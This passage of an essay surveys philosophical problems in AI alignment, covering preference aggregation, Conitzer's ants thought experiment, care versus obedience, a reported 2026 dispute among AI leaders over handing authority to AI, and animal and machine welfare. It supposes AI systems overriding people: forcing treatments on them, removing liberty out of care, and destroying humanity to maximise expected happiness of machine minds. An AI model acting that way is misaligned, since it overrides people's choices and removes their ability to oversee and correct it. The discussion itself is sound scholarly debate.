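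Ageing can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the population divides into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Treat everyone | Treat volunteers | Treat nobody |
| Liberals | Treat volunteers | Treat nobody | Treat everyone |
| Egalitarians | Treat nobody | Treat everyone | Treat volunteers |

The egalitarians dislike the treatment, but they would dislike a world divided into mortals and immortals even more. Two thirds of people prefer treating everyone to treating only volunteers, two thirds prefer treating only volunteers to treating nobody, and two thirds prefer treating nobody to treating everyone. So whichever of these the system chooses, a majority would prefer one of the others.

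Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule that produces a consistent ranking can meet four reasonable conditions: it works for any set of individual rankings, it ranks one option above another if everyone does, it compares two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't let one person dictate the result.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it applies to rules that use only the order of people's preferences, and Yudkowsky's procedure also uses their strength. If the liberals care far more about avoiding forced treatment than the other groups care about anything, treating volunteers may be the best answer. But the system would then need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and people may also disagree about how to do that.

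Survival is also a much easier case than ageing. Suppose the table had a fourth option, in which everyone dies, and all three groups put it last. Any rule that respects unanimous preferences would then rank it below the other three. An AI doesn't need a complete ranking of possible futures to avoid one that almost everybody puts last. Sornette and colleagues accept that people share the aim that humanity should persist, but call it a "negative constraint" that gives no guidance on other conflicts. They are right, but avoiding extinction is the half of the original problem that most worried the people who posed it.

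People probably agree on more than survival. Sornette and colleagues themselves treat the avoidance of suffering as a minimal basis for morality, and Gabriel finds broad support for protection from violence. Some conflicts may also be easier to resolve than they look. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) describe two friends choosing a restaurant, one of whom wants Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second noodles, a Thai restaurant will satisfy both. A superintelligence might find similar solutions to conflicts that people consider fundamental. But the example works because neither friend cares what the other eats. No such solution would satisfy both someone who wants to live forever and someone who objects to anybody doing so.

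More worryingly, Sornette and colleagues argue that advanced AI could make conflicts escalate before institutions can adapt. Societies with incompatible aims have often coexisted because change was slow and its effects were local, and AI could remove those delays. This could happen even if every AI faithfully served its own user.

### Humans aligned with ants

All the accounts so far assume that people could understand the options, at least after some education. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer questions this assumption by supposing that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as the ants conceive of them. He presents the thought experiment as seven imaginary memoirs by humans under different arrangements.

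| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans don't know what to do |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to colonies |
| Study the world freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, but many colonies collapse |
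| Only give the ants information | They can explain where food is, but not infectious disease |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that never leave the Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council debates the matter, and engineers build spaceships for ants |

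The anteater farms are a familiar kind of failure, except that the ants could not have understood the problem even afterwards. The later arrangements avoid the farms, but humans can't cure the fungus if they may act only in ways that ants understand, and if they are free to do more, they must guess what ants would want in situations no ant can imagine. The council decides, for example, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

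Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants rather than the ants' wishes. Yudkowsky's procedure has the same serious problem when it extrapolates far, because an extrapolated person who can judge options far beyond human understanding may have too little in common with the original to speak for them.

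The comparison with ants fails in several ways. Conitzer notes that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI, but he thinks this difference does not matter for his purpose. Language is a more important difference, as it is for trade, because people, unlike ants, can learn science, ask questions and object. People can also judge results without understanding the methods, as patients do with antibiotics. Few people could follow the biochemistry of a treatment for ageing, but most could understand what it would be like to live for centuries in a world with few children. People would be in the ants' position only if the important results were also beyond their understanding.

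Conitzer sees little reason to be confident that superintelligence would go only slightly beyond human understanding, leaving people able to follow its reasoning with help. He notes that people still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively after a century. He finds it more realistic that an AI with vastly superior abilities in a few areas could threaten humanity before anyone builds a true superintelligence. Present alignment methods might work for such a system. For a true superintelligence, he suggests alignment may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the other problems of philosophy.

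### Caring for people or obeying them

If people can't give a superhuman system sensible instructions, perhaps it should care about people instead. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he did not know how to build them. He said that a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

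Sarma and Hay suggested a related idea in 2016. They divide human values into the emotions people share with other mammals, human reasoning, and thousands of years of culture. An AI that started with an approximate model of mammalian attachment and care might need fewer examples to learn the rest, and so make fewer dangerous mistakes while learning. They give the example of a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, but doesn't realise that the family loves it.

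One clear advantage of care over obedience is that it gives a system a reason to protect people even when they have given no instructions, or when someone orders it to hurt them. An obedient system is only as good as its orders, and it may need new ones when nobody has time to give them. In terms of the argument's second premise, a caring system is by definition not indifferent.

But not every mammalian instinct is reassuring. Sarma and Hay's list of shared emotions also includes anger and territoriality, and Sornette and colleagues point out that a starving lioness may kill and eat her cubs. A mother also usually favours her own children over other people's. Developers would have to select care from among these instincts, extend it to all of humanity and make it last under pressure. Biology offers no ready-made example of care like this.

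A system that cares about people could still oppress them. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and danger but take away their liberty. He thinks people who want to help a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because humans are poor at predicting what others would want and too inclined to interfere. A caring system could treat everyone for ageing by force, just as parents vaccinate a protesting child. Parents, however, normally expect the child to grow up and take over. Yudkowsky wanted the same for humanity, and hoped that extrapolated volition would give people time to become wise enough to decide by direct vote.

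A system could combine obedience and care by refusing to do serious harm and otherwise leaving decisions to people, advising them when it disagreed. It would offer the treatment for ageing, explain the consequences and accept a refusal. This gives up some benefits that people would later have been glad of, as in Conitzer's arrangement in which the humans could only give information. But it protects people if the system is wrong about what is good for them.

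### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show machines drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive less or not at all. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI but had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

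Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender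 human free will’*.

The executives' stated positions are therefore close. It is harder to say where carrying out a task becomes governing. In the comparison with self-driving cars, statistics can settle which driver is better because almost everyone wants fewer crashes. Statistics could also show that a treatment for ageing is safe, but not whether a country should restrict births to make room for people who no longer die, because people disagree about what to aim for. On Gabriel's account, that decision must be made on fair terms as well as competently.

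Even so, people could lose control one task at a time. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Governments might then still hold all their formal powers but have little basis for refusing an AI's advice. Amodei gave a related reason for keeping people involved in AI research. He thinks AI systems could outrun human control if they build their successors with too much autonomy.

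### Animals and sentient machines

Soares and Fallenstein's footnote suggested serving all sentient beings, which could differ greatly from serving only humans. A system that served only people's present wishes might make factory farming cheaper and spread it to other planets. Gabriel thinks that aligning AI with principles could protect animals, future generations and the natural world in ways that aligning it with people's preferences or interests might not.

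Yudkowsky's procedure begins with the people alive today and lets their extrapolated wishes decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He expected moral growth to help, and listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among practices that people might one day regard as crimes. But animals, and conscious machines if anyone builds them, would have no say unless people gave them one. Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish majority might let people create innocent sentient beings on their own computers and torture them.

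Some writers think the interests of machines should already count. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that humanity should align itself with the needs of AI as well as aligning AI with human needs, and suggests that the exploitation of increasingly capable machines may echo colonialism. Others fear that concern for machines will endanger people. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

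Simple arithmetic supports that fear if a system tries to maximize total happiness. Suppose the resources that support one happy person could run 1,000 machine minds, each just as happy if it is conscious at all. Even if the system thought there was only a 1% chance that they were conscious, replacing the person would produce ten times as much expected happiness as keeping them. The system could then destroy humanity even though it counted every person's happiness.

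Conitzer raises a similar possibility for those who believe in objective moral truths. A superintelligence might discover that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. He asks whether people would be willing to let that happen.

Designers could avoid both outcomes by treating human survival as a limit and weighing other beings' interests within it. This favours humans, and a strict utilitarian would object. But human extinction is irreversible, while people who survive can later decide to give animals or machines more protection. Still, no later decision would undo what animals or conscious machines suffer in the meantime.
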